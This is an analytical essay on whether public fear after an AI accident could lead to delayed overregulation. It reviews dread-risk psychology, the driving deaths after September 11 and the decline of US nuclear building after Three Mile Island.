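# Whether public dread after an AI accident would lead to delayed overregulation, as is said of nuclear power after Chernobyl and Fukushima

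## What dread risk is, and how to tell an overreaction from a justified response

Psychologists use the term "dread risk" for an unlikely hazard that could kill many people at once and that people feel is uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic. Reactor meltdowns and terrorist attacks are dread risks, but car crashes are not, although they kill far more people in most countries. Fear of dread risks can itself cause harm. After September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which led to more road deaths. In *Fear Of Dread Risks*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2015) calls these extra deaths a second strike. The term can also cover any further harm that people or governments cause out of fear after a disaster.

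Nuclear power is the usual example of a second strike by governments. Reactors failed at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. On the usual account, the accidents frightened the public, governments closed reactors or stopped building them, utilities burned coal and gas instead, and the pollution killed more people than the reactors would have. If that account is right, artificial intelligence may follow the same course, with a bad accident, a surge of dread and then, perhaps years later, rules that do more harm than they prevent. Nuclear power is a natural comparison because it has already been through the accidents, the fear and the heavy regulation, and there are decades of data on what people used in its place. AI also shares some of the traits that make reactors frightening. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*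 (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes it as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability.

But to check the claim that "the public took fright, so people died", one needs to know what people felt, why governments acted, and what would have happened otherwise. Even good evidence that people were afraid doesn't show that anyone died as a result.

### How psychologists measure dread

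In the late 1970s a group of psychologists in Oregon, including Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic, began measuring how people perceive risk. In their psychometric method, people rate each hazard on a list using a set of scales. One early study used thirty activities and technologies and nine scales. Five of the scales covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or years later, whether those exposed can control it, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people have learned to live with it or dread it. The other four covered how new the risk was, how well scientists understood it, how well the people exposed understood it, and how often a mishap would prove fatal. Students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and professional risk assessors all rated the hazards, and the four groups' average ratings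 were similar. Nuclear power was rated at or near the bad end of every scale.

Many of these scales overlap. People who call a hazard uncontrollable also tend to call it catastrophic. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, replaces many correlated scores with a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the pattern. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), a review in *Science*, mapped hazards on two such dimensions. Hazards score high on the first, dread risk, when people see them as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears the danger and who gets the benefit. They score high on the second, unknown risk, when people see them as new, unobservable, poorly understood and slow to show their harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. The higher a hazard's dread score, the more people wanted strict regulation, and unknown risk predicted this less well.

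Slovic also drew from the map the idea of an accident's signal value, which is how far people take the accident as a warning that the whole technology is more dangerous, or less understood, than they had thought. A train wreck can kill many people without changing anyone's mind about trains, while a small mishap in a reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause an uproar because people read it as a sign that the operators do not understand what they are running and that worse is on the way. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, lists events alongside the messages that the public may take from them. When regulators resign on grounds of conscience, people may conclude that the managers are hiding something. When regulators announce that a contaminant in the water poses very little risk compared with other risks, people may conclude that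 the managers do not care who gets hurt.

Reacting to an accident's signal value is not irrational in itself. If a minor accident reveals that engineers misjudged how often a valve sticks, everyone living near a plant with the same valve has learned something, and the number of people hurt is a poor measure of how much. But it can be hard to tell whether a frightening accident reveals something about the technology or only about one plant.

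Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) argue in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* that it isn't a mistake to fear dread risks more than common ones. They compare an event that kills many people at once with a hazard that kills the same number over several years. In their simplest illustration, a population of 40 loses five young adults, either all in one step or one at a time over five steps. Young adults have children, so the sudden loss also shrinks the next generation sooner. By the time the two populations are level again, the one that suffered the sudden loss has lost 20 more person-years of life. Simulations with the age structure of the United States showed the same pattern, most strongly when the victims were children or young adults.

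The arithmetic is correct, but it is a weak defence of nuclear dread. The simulated American disaster killed a fifth of an age group, which is many millions of people. Much of the gap also comes from the deaths happening earlier. And Bodemer and colleagues hold the number of deaths equal, whereas nuclear power may kill far fewer people than its substitutes. At most, their result is a reason to give sudden deaths somewhat more weight while still taking into account how many people die.

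### How fear becomes policy

The public does not write regulations, so its fear can only affect them through some mechanism. The literature has three main accounts of this mechanism, and they lead to different expectations about what would happen after an accident.

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that when emotions are strong, people focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in a hypothetical study. Some faced a chance of losing $20. The median person offered $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the loss and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, which is roughly what textbook rationality requires. Others faced a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. They offered $7 to avoid a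 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, a difference of only $3 for a risk 99 times as large.

In a study closer to regulation, Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and the description of the cancer was plain or gruesome. With the plain description, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average offer from $71 to $194. With the gruesome one, the offer rose from $133 to $241, a much smaller proportional increase. Sunstein acknowledges that the difference between the increases was not statistically significant, so the arsenic study adds only a little to the one on shocks. Work by Peter Sandman and colleagues bears more directly on reactors. When they described identical risks from nuclear waste and from radon, a natural radioactive gas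 that seeps into houses, people felt far more threatened by the waste. Outrage at the waste had nearly the same effect as a 4,000-fold difference in the actual risk.

If fear works this way in politics, demand for new rules should come quickly and depend on how vivid the worst case is, and reassuring statistics should hardly reduce it. Talking about a tiny risk tends to raise concern even when most of the talk is reassurance. It is less clear whether the demand should last. Sunstein notes that people rush to buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, then let it lapse as the memory fades. He attributes that pattern to the availability heuristic, a related idea that people judge an event to be likely when examples come easily to mind. Availability makes a meltdown seem more probable, while probability neglect makes people give less weight to how probable it is. Sunstein concedes that it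 is often hard to tell in practice which of them is at work.

The second account concerns groups rather than individuals. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) defines an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process of collective belief formation. Someone says that a hazard is serious. Others who know little about it take the claim as information and repeat it, which makes the danger easier to call to mind and so more believable. People with private doubts keep quiet because doubting looks callous. Informational and reputational motives both favour the belief, and public debate can end up with hardly any dissent. Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs", who try to set off cascades that serve their own agenda, and cite environmental organisations' use of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

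People in a cascade need not be foolish, since following better-informed neighbours is usually sensible. A cascade can just as well spread a true belief, and Kuran and Sunstein say that campaigns of this sort often do good by forcing attention to problems that a sluggish public had ignored. Their model has three implications to check against the cases. The strength of the response should depend heavily on who was campaigning, so similar accidents could have very different consequences. Cascades can stay local, so one country may panic while its neighbour does not. Mistaken beliefs may also last indefinitely, rather than weakening as memories of the accident fade. The model's weakness is that almost any strong reaction looks like a cascade afterwards, so calling it one explains nothing without evidence that people copied one another or hid their doubts.

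Kasperson and colleagues offer the widest account of the three, the social amplification of risk. They compare news of a hazard to a signal passing through a chain of relays. In the first stage, scientists, agencies, newspapers, activists and friends receive the news, select from it, add their own slant and pass it on. In the second, people and institutions interpret the news and act on it, and their actions have further consequences, which spread from the plant to the company, then to the industry and sometimes to unrelated technologies. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption from all makers fell by more than a quarter. Reactions to a hazard can also add physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors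 more often for safety checks, although stopping and starting are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

The relays can weaken a signal as well as strengthen it. Indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt cause less alarm than their death tolls would justify, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. On their account, we should expect underreaction to some hazards, overreaction to others, and damage well beyond the firm at fault. They call their framework fledgling and leave open whether it will ever predict which accidents provoke a strong public reaction.

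Scholars disagree about whether a risk can be separated from the public's reaction to it. Sunstein thinks that a hazard has a probability and a size, and that frightened people often misjudge them. His review of Slovic's work, *The Laws of Fear* (2001), concludes that sensible policy follows the statistics rather than ordinary people's judgment. Kasperson and colleagues argue that there is no "true" risk separate from a socially distorted one, because lost trust, ruined businesses and stricter rules are among the real consequences of an accident, and conventional risk analysis leaves them out. They have a point about the consequences, but finding out whether closing a reactor saved lives requires a count of lives that does not depend on how people felt about the reactor.

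### What makes a response an overreaction

The political scientist Moshe Maor has done the most to develop "overreaction" as a concept rather than an insult. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* defines it as a policy that imposes objective or perceived social costs without offsetting objective or perceived benefits. Counting perceptions as well as facts suits the study of politics, where voters' beliefs about a policy decide its fate. It is less suitable for the nuclear question, because a closure may have killed people even if most voters welcomed it, and a rule may be saving lives even if the whole industry resents it. A narrower definition works better for rules about dangerous technology. A regulatory overreaction is a rule or closure whose expected costs exceed its expected benefits, judged on what officials could have known when they adopted it.

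Leaders sometimes overreact on purpose. Maor (2021), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, finds that political executives do this mostly when they are vulnerable to voters, and that pandering to public opinion is one reason. A minister who closes a plant after an accident may understand the risk and not be frightened by it.

A rule's strictness doesn't show whether it is an overreaction, since a very strict rule can cost little for the deaths it prevents and a mild one can be useless. Caution isn't always safe either, because precautions create hazards of their own, as Sunstein (2005) points out in *Precautions against What?*. The most important of these hazards usually come from substitution, meaning whatever people use in place of the technology they avoid or restrict. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser count the added risk people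 take on when they drive to avoid flying among the harms of overreaction. Similarly, an assessment of restrictions on nuclear power is incomplete if it counts deaths from reactors but not from coal.

Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, defines overreaction in a way meant to keep hindsight out of the judgement. Governments overreact when they respond to an exaggerated or illusory threat, or when they could realistically have met a real one by much cheaper or less risky means. They underreact when they fail to act early or firmly enough given the knowledge and means they had. The word "realistically" matters because some errors were unavoidable. In the 2009 swine flu outbreak, the World Health Organization judged the spread of the virus correctly but was slow to recognise and announce that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu, and many countries overreacted.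 Meyer says it is harder to decide whether the misjudgement of severity could have been avoided than to see it in hindsight. He also warns against studying only one kind of failure. Investigators who look only at missed warnings will keep recommending more warnings and earlier action, which makes overreaction more likely.

### An invented example

Suppose a country's engineers put the chance of a major accident somewhere in its fleet of nuclear plants at 1% a year, and an accident would kill 200 people. The expected toll is 0.01 × 200, or two deaths a year. If parliament banned the plants, air pollution from the substitute fuel would kill five people a year. On these numbers, the ban would be an overreaction, because it would cause three more deaths a year than it could be expected to prevent.

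Now suppose an accident happens, and investigators find a design fault that every plant shares. They raise the estimated chance of an accident to 4% a year. The expected toll becomes eight deaths a year, so a ban that prevents those eight and causes five saves a net three lives a year. (The break-even point is 2.5%, since 0.025 × 200 = 5.) The substitute fuel is as dirty as before. The calculation changed only because the accident taught people something about the plants, which is a legitimate effect of its signal value. Whether the ban is an overreaction depends on whether 4% was a reasonable estimate or one inflated by fear.

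As a third option, parliament could keep the plants and order repairs that halve the chance of an accident. The plants would stand idle for part of each year during the repairs, and the fuel burned to replace their power would kill one person every two years.

| Policy | If the chance of an accident is 1% a year | If it is 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Prevents 2 deaths a year, causes 5: three more deaths | Prevents 8, causes 5: three fewer deaths |
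| Repairs | Prevents 1, causes 0.5: half a death fewer | Prevents 4, causes 0.5: three and a half fewer |

The repairs are the best option in both columns, so a strict repair order would be justified even on the engineers' original estimate. At 4%, the ban is better than doing nothing and slightly worse than the repairs. It is therefore not an overreaction on a plain comparison of costs and benefits, but it might be one on Meyer's test, because a much cheaper remedy was available. Sometimes people disagree about a real closure only because one compares it with inaction and the other with the best alternative.

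The example also shows that later events are poor evidence of whether a country was right to keep or ban its plants. If the chance of an accident is 1% a year, ten years will pass without one about 90% of the time. If it is 4%, that still happens about 66% of the time. So a country that kept its plants and had no accident in ten years has learned little about which estimate was right. A country that banned them has learned nothing about this, because it has no plants left to observe.

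Fear is itself unpleasant and changes how people live. Sunstein accepts this in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), where he argues that governments should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits of doing so outweigh the costs. In the example, at a 1% chance of an accident, peace of mind would have to be worth three lives a year for the ban to break even. Perhaps it sometimes is. But an assessment should list the value of peace of mind separately, so that readers can see how large it is. Otherwise the argument becomes circular, because people's fear would justify the ban however small the danger, and any technology that frightened enough people would automatically fail the test.

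### What "delayed" means

"Delayed overregulation" can refer to two delays. Policy lag is the time between an incident and the rule or closure made in response. Harm lag is the time between that rule or closure and the harm it causes. Suppose a reactor fails, parliament bans new plants three years later, and the first of the cancelled plants would have opened seven years after the ban. A coal station runs in its place. The policy lag is three years and the harm lag is at least seven, or longer if the coal smoke kills through diseases that take years to develop. The two lags need not be similar in length, because a government can order its reactors shut within a week of an accident and the closures can cause deaths for decades afterwards.

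A long policy lag makes it harder to attribute the rule to the accident, since elections, recessions and changes in fuel prices could also have influenced it in the meantime. It also makes panic a less likely explanation, because officials had time to read the investigators' reports, although a cascade already under way could continue even after those reports came out. A long harm lag hides the harm a policy does. If a reactor closure leads to more air pollution, for example, the resulting deaths are statistical, meaning that researchers can estimate them across a population but can't tie any one victim to the cause. Sunstein thinks that people pay more attention to probabilities once they can plainly see the consequences of ignoring them, and a long harm lag keeps those consequences out of view for years.

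### Five questions for every case

1. Did fear rise? Frightening headlines are not enough to show it. A backlash, meaning a marked rise in public opposition to a technology after an incident, should appear in polls, votes, protests or lawsuits, and it has to be a rise over what came before. Opposition that was already climbing at the same rate does not count.

2. Did policy change, and how fast? The answer needs a particular rule, closure or moratorium with a date on it. A company that cancels a plant because it has run out of money has made a business decision, even if it does so the month after an accident.

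3. Did the accident cause the change? This calls for a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the accident. Trends from before the accident help, and so do comparisons with places where people had less reason to be afraid. Of the five questions this is probably the one that popular accounts most often skip, because the order of events seems to answer it.

4. Did the response cost more than it saved? A different counterfactual is needed, one in which the accident happens and the policy does not. It has to include the substitutes, and it has to use the odds as officials could have judged them at the time.

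5. Did it last? If fading memory governs these things, rules should loosen as the accident recedes. If cascades do, they may never loosen. Maor has a term for the persistent kind, the policy bubble, which a summary reposted by the research site beSpacific describes as an overreaction that positive feedback reinforces over a relatively long period. Physical facts matter here too. A parliament can repeal a ban in an afternoon, but a dismantled reactor stays dismantled, and engineers who left the industry may not come back, so the effects of a fear can go on long after the fear has gone.

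## Driving instead of flying after September 11

The idea of a second strike comes from American road statistics for the year after September 11, 2001. Hijackers crashed four airliners that day and killed about 3,000 people. Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* reports that in December 2001 the psychologist David Myers predicted that frightened Americans would drive instead of fly, and that about 800 more of them would die on the roads in 2002 as a result. Gigerenzer (2004) tested the idea in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, using crash data from the last three months of 2001. In those months, 353 more people died in crashes than the average for the same months of 1996 to 2000, which is more than the 256 who died on the planes.

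### How Gigerenzer arrived at 1,500 deaths

Gigerenzer extended the analysis to 18 months in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006). Air passenger miles were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. Nobody recorded how many of the missing passengers drove instead, so Gigerenzer looked for a rise in driving that began after the attacks and later faded. Such a rise should be largest on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. The table shows the growth in miles driven compared with the same months a year earlier.

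| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | 0.9% | 1% |
| October to December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

Fatal crashes followed a similar course. Their number had been very stable, at about 2,500 each February and 3,500 each August, and in the first eight months of 2001 there were only nine more a month than the five-year average. From October 2001 the number was above average every month for a year, and in most months it was higher than in any of the previous five years, before it returned to normal. After subtracting the earlier excess of nine a month, Gigerenzer counted 1,505 extra fatal crashes. At an average of 1.06 deaths per crash, that gives 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of people aboard the planes.

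The extra driving looks too small to explain all of those deaths. Over the twelve months, mileage grew about two percentage points faster than it had before the attacks. There were roughly 36,000 fatal crashes a year, so 2% more driving at the usual risk would add about 720 crashes and 760 deaths. That is close to Myers's prediction but half of Gigerenzer's total.

The last row of the table is also hard to explain. It compares the winter of 2002–03 with the winter before, when mileage was already high. If people had gone back to flying, mileage should have fallen clearly, but it only stopped growing. So most of the extra driving continued after the extra deaths had stopped.

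### Switching to cars, or driving worse

Gigerenzer did not report tests of statistical significance. *Driving under the influence (of stress)* (Su, Tran and colleagues, 2009) tested the data for the last three months of 2001 and found no significant national rise in miles driven or road deaths. It also raised a good objection to the mileage figures, which *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) set out in detail. American driving grew by an average of 2.91% a year between 1970 and 2004, so growth of 2.9% in late 2001 was ordinary. The unusual months were those before the attacks, when driving hardly grew.

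Su and colleagues did find a rise in road deaths in the Northeast, the region around New York, and in fatal crashes there that involved a citation for drink or drugs. The amount of driving in the region had not risen significantly. They concluded that stress from the attacks had made people drive worse.

The distinction matters for any comparison with nuclear power. Someone who drives to Chicago because she is afraid to fly replaces a small risk with a larger one, as a country might when it burns coal instead of running reactors. There is no such substitution when someone crashes on the way to work because she is exhausted and upset.

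Other evidence also points to stress. Discover reported that road deaths in Israel rose by 69% three days after attacks that killed more than ten people, and the researchers suspected that people had gone back to their routines before they had recovered. A meta-analysis cited in *Alcohol Use and COVID-19*, a review of drinking after recent crises, found increased drinking for up to two years after terrorist attacks.

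The location of the American deaths also fits poorly with a simple switch from planes to cars. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan projected the trend from the first eight months of 2001 and found 1,018 more deaths than expected in the last three months, nearly three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same period. But the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004) reports that the largest increase was on local roads. Miles driven on rural interstates were 4% above expectation while deaths there were only 1% above, and pedestrians and cyclists bore a disproportionate share of the toll. People who drive to another city instead of flying do use local roads at both ends, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the pattern.

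National totals do not show whether the people who died would otherwise have flown, as a reply to Gigerenzer subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* points out. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what individuals did from figures for a whole population. The closest thing to individual evidence is an analysis by the psychologist Jonathan Baron, cited by Ayton and colleagues. It found that fatal crashes rose more among out-of-state drivers than among drivers in their home state, as one would expect if people were making long trips by car.

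Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer devised a better test in 2012 by comparing states. If stress was killing people, deaths should have risen most near New York, where surveys had found the strongest stress reactions. If people were switching to cars, deaths should have risen wherever switching was easy. They measured how easy it was to switch by the miles of major highway per inhabitant and, as a check, by registered cars per inhabitant.

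The results mostly supported the idea that people switched from flying to driving. Ayton and colleagues report that monthly driving per inhabitant rose by an average of 27.2 miles in late 2001 from a year earlier, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Driving increased somewhat more in states closer to New York, but the opportunity to drive explained the differences between states much better. Traffic deaths rose with miles driven, not with closeness to New York. According to the Max Planck Society's *More traffic deaths in wake of 9/11* (2012), some of the large increases were in the Midwest, which had plenty of roads and cars.

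This answers part of the challenge from Su and colleagues. Their national test compared mileage in three months of 2001 with the same months of 1999 and 2000. That is only nine monthly totals, so a real rise of 2% or 3% could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The comparison of states uses more data. Its main weakness is that distance from New York is a crude measure of fear, since people in Ohio watched the same pictures on television.

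Some Americans probably died because they drove instead of flying. Because driving increased so little, an estimate of several hundred deaths is easier to defend than one of 1,500. The remaining deaths may have been due more to stress, drinking or chance. If the long-run growth rate is the right baseline, even an estimate of several hundred may be too high.

### Madrid, London and Tokyo

On March 11, 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. In *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, López-Rousseau (2005) examined whether Spaniards then switched from trains to cars and died in greater numbers on the roads, as Americans had after avoiding planes. Train travel fell by 4% to 6% for two months, but highway traffic and fatal accidents also fell.

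López-Rousseau suggested that decades of terrorism had made Spaniards less easily alarmed, and that Spain had less of a car culture. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer favoured the second explanation, noting that Spain had about 600 cars per 1,000 people and the United States about 800.

That is still a lot of cars, so ownership alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The fall in train travel was also small and brief, so even if every lost passenger had driven instead, the extra deaths might have been too few to detect. Von Winterfeldt and Prager (2010) point out in *Estimating behavioral changes for transportation modes after terrorist attacks* that passenger figures are unavailable for the commuter trains that the bombers attacked.

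London had also lived through decades of bombings, yet people there changed how they travelled. On July 7, 2005, bombs on three Underground trains and a bus killed 52 people. Ayton and colleagues used trends from other years to predict how many people would have travelled without the attacks. From late June 2005 to the following March, Londoners made 7.1% fewer Underground journeys than predicted, and counts of cyclists on main roads were 10.6% higher. In the second half of 2005, 1,604 cyclists were hurt or killed, 214 more than predicted. Car casualties did not rise. Few Londoners could have switched to cars, because drivers had to pay £8 to enter the centre on a weekday and parking was scarce.

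Cycling was a much more dangerous substitute. In 2004 it killed about 153 people per billion trips, compared with about 9 on the Underground, where most deaths were suicides or followed trespassing on the line. But there were probably very few extra deaths. London averaged 16 cyclist deaths and 3,452 injuries a year, and at that ratio 214 extra casualties would include about one death. The figure of 214 is slightly too high, because cyclist casualties were already 2.8% above prediction in the first half of the year. Allowing for that leaves about 175.

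A separate London study, which von Winterfeldt and Prager summarise, also found more cycling but no increase in deaths or accidents. One extra death would have been impossible to detect. The studies may disagree about accidents because of the baseline they used. Cyclist casualties had been falling for years, so a comparison that ignores this trend would understate the excess.

After a sect released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 12 people, researchers found no significant fall in passenger numbers. Von Winterfeldt and Prager mention the shortage of other ways to travel as one possible reason.

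So fear of a technology does not reliably lead to deaths from its substitute. That happens only if people have a substitute they can use, the substitute is more dangerous than what they are avoiding, and enough people switch for long enough. Americans had cars and highways, Londoners had bicycles, and many of Tokyo's commuters may have had no practical choice but the subway.

### Private choices and government rules

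Whether the Americans who drove made a mistake depends on what they could have known. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that driving 12 miles is about as risky as taking one nonstop flight. By that estimate, a 600-mile drive is about fifty times as risky as the flight it replaces, so flying would have had to become about fifty times as dangerous to justify the switch. Nobody in October 2001 could rule out more attacks, and Ayton and colleagues note that someone tried and failed to blow up an American airliner 14 weeks after September 11. Even so, a fiftyfold increase in the danger of flying was a lot to expect.

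The road deaths began within months and, on Gigerenzer's account, resulted from individual travellers' own decisions to drive. The case therefore supports the claim that frightened people can choose a more dangerous substitute, but it is not evidence that governments overreact to accidents, or that they do so after a long delay. The excess deaths also ended after a year, without the repeal of any law.

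Government rules later pushed some travellers onto the roads. About ten weeks after the attacks, Congress passed an aviation security law that required airports to screen all checked baggage by the end of 2002. Airports began screening at different times, so *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) could compare airports that had started with airports that had not. It also compared passengers starting their journeys with passengers changing planes, whose bags nobody screened again. Screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journeys by about 6% and had no such effect on those changing planes. The reduction was about 16% for short trips from the fifty busiest airports, where driving was the easiest alternative.

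Blalock and colleagues estimated that the screening led to 129 road deaths in the last quarter of 2002. They multiplied 3.2 million lost trips by 2.7 flights per trip, then by 15 road deaths per million fewer boardings, a rate from their earlier work on September 11. They call the result very rough, and nobody observed these deaths directly. Gigerenzer's count of fatal crashes had returned to normal by then, although 129 deaths in a quarter would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. *The impact of the September 11th security fee and passenger wait time* (Rossiter and Dresner, 2004) likewise found that a new ticket fee and longer airport waits diverted travellers to the roads and increased deaths, with the waits probably having the larger effect.

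This is closer to what people say happened with nuclear power, because a rule adopted after a disaster made the safer technology less attractive. The law came about ten weeks after the attacks and the screening up to 15 months after them, and the harm followed almost at once. Whether the screening was an overreaction depends on how many attacks it was likely to prevent, which Blalock and colleagues do not estimate. Ayton and colleagues cite an analysis by Mark Stewart and John Mueller, who estimated that the increase in American homeland security spending as a whole cost between $64 million and $600 million per life saved. Regulators normally accept $1 million to $10 million. If those figures are roughly right, much of the spending was an overreaction, but they rest on guesses about attacks that never took place.

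## Three Mile Island and the decline of nuclear building in the United States

Many accounts date the decline of American nuclear power to March 28, 1979, when a water pump stopped at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. If those accounts are right, fear of reactors did far more harm than the airport screening that followed September 11, because utilities that gave up on nuclear plants kept burning coal for decades.

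The pump served the plant's second reactor, which had been supplying power for only a year. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) describes what went wrong next. Emergency pumps started, but a valve left closed after maintenance blocked their water for eight minutes. A relief valve then opened to let out pressure and stuck open, draining cooling water. The control panel did not show this, so the operators shut off a pump that was replacing the lost water. About half the core melted before engineers found the open valve, but the steel vessel around the core held.

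Little radiation escaped. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) cites official estimates that people nearby received 1.7 millirem on average, less than two days of natural background radiation, and at most about 83 millirem. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem. The regulator found no injuries or deaths. The environmental group Bellona points to a 1997 study in which Steven Wing reported that lung cancer and leukaemia were ten times as common downwind of the plant as upwind. The official doses are too small to produce a tenfold difference, so Wing's result would require those estimates to be badly wrong.

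### What the polls show

The news was frightening all the same. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to hide it, had opened less than two weeks earlier. The plant's spokesmen made reassuring statements that they then had to retract. In a New York Times poll, 36% of respondents thought the accident would produce a mushroom cloud. These details come from *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which also summarises a long series of polls compiled by Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap. Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building nuclear plants and 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, about 45% supported it and 45% opposed it. Support seems to have recovered briefly a few months later, then fallen again.

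Other pollsters found less change. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls in the magazine Resources, concluded that support did not erode. In April 1979 Harris still found 52% in favour of building more plants. Gallup found 63% who thought it important to have more of them to meet future energy needs, according to *Nuclear Power*, an essay on Libertarianism.org. The wording of the question matters because people can think the country needs reactors without wanting one nearby. In October 1978, five months before the accident, Harris found 56% against a plant in their own community and 35% in favour, a sharp reversal of its earlier results.

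So opposition was already growing. *Don't let nuclear accidents scare you away from nuclear power* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020) reports that support fell from a record 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, but some of that fall probably came before the accident.

Some of the later decline may also have had other causes. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* dates the drop in support for building more plants to three years after the accident. In 1979 Americans faced an energy crisis and the Iranian revolution, but by 1982 they saw no need for new plants. By 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed expanding nuclear energy, according to *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, a 2025 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

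It is hard to say how long the effect of Three Mile Island lasted, because Chernobyl followed seven years later. Support for the broader idea of using nuclear energy for electricity fell from 55% of Americans in 1989 to 45% in 1999, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*. Gallup found an even split in 2019. Since then, Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy* has described support as being at a record high.

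### New rules and what they bought

President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, which criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for lax oversight and recommended abolishing the agency. Carter's government reorganised it instead. The NRC had been issuing about 11 construction permits a year, with a peak of 23 in 1974. After 1979 it approved no new plants until 2012.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission became stricter with existing plants. The Heritage Foundation's *Three Mile Island and Chernobyl* lists more inspections, at least two resident inspectors for each plant, and extra equipment to monitor and limit accidents. The industry set up its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and helps them share training and information.

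Evidence on the cost of these changes is patchy. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a report for Congress, found that modifying existing reactors had been very expensive, but also that several utilities had recently met their budgets and schedules under the new procedures. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause ...?*, found that the fastest projects begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years to build. Those begun in 1973 and 1974 took much longer, perhaps because they were far enough along in 1979 that changing them meant rebuilding. Koomey and Hultman call this only suggestive, because utilities had other reasons to slow down. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident in those years.

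The accident gave engineers good reason to think that reactors were more dangerous than they had assumed. In the mid-1970s, some believed that the chance of severe core damage was about one in a million per reactor per year. According to IEER (1999), a research group critical of nuclear power, the accident and plant-by-plant studies in the 1980s raised the estimate to around one in 3,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that raises the expected rate from one severe accident in 10,000 years to one in 30. The one-in-a-million figure was the optimists' estimate, so the comparison may exaggerate how much engineers learned. But a melted core destroys an expensive plant even if nobody is hurt, so at odds of one in 3,000, some tightening of safety rules was clearly worth the cost.

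It is less clear how much the new rules improved safety. The Effective Altruism Forum post cites internal NRC reports suggesting that the agency often failed to inspect plants and lacked the knowledge to tell them what to change. The post credits the industry's own efforts with doing more for safety. American reactors did become more reliable, producing around 60% of their maximum output until 1985 and 90% by 2000, according to Poberejsky and Gex, though a plant can run steadily without being safe.

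### Why utilities had already stopped ordering reactors

By 1979 American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, calculated that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. In a longer 2011 post, they added that utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

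The main reason was that utilities had planned for demand to grow faster than it did. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year in the 1960s, which doubles it in a decade. After the oil shocks of the 1970s it grew by about 3% a year, which adds only a third in a decade. Utilities normally keep spare capacity equal to 15% to 20% of peak demand. By 1975 they had 35%, and the figure stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984. They had little use for the plants they were already building, let alone new ones.

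Utilities were also paying more to build nuclear plants. Interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which was especially damaging for plants that cost billions and earned nothing until they opened. Some utilities had begun construction with as little as 10% of the design finished. A 1978 federal law also opened electricity generation to independent companies, whose investors would have to bear cost overruns that utilities had been able to pass on to customers.

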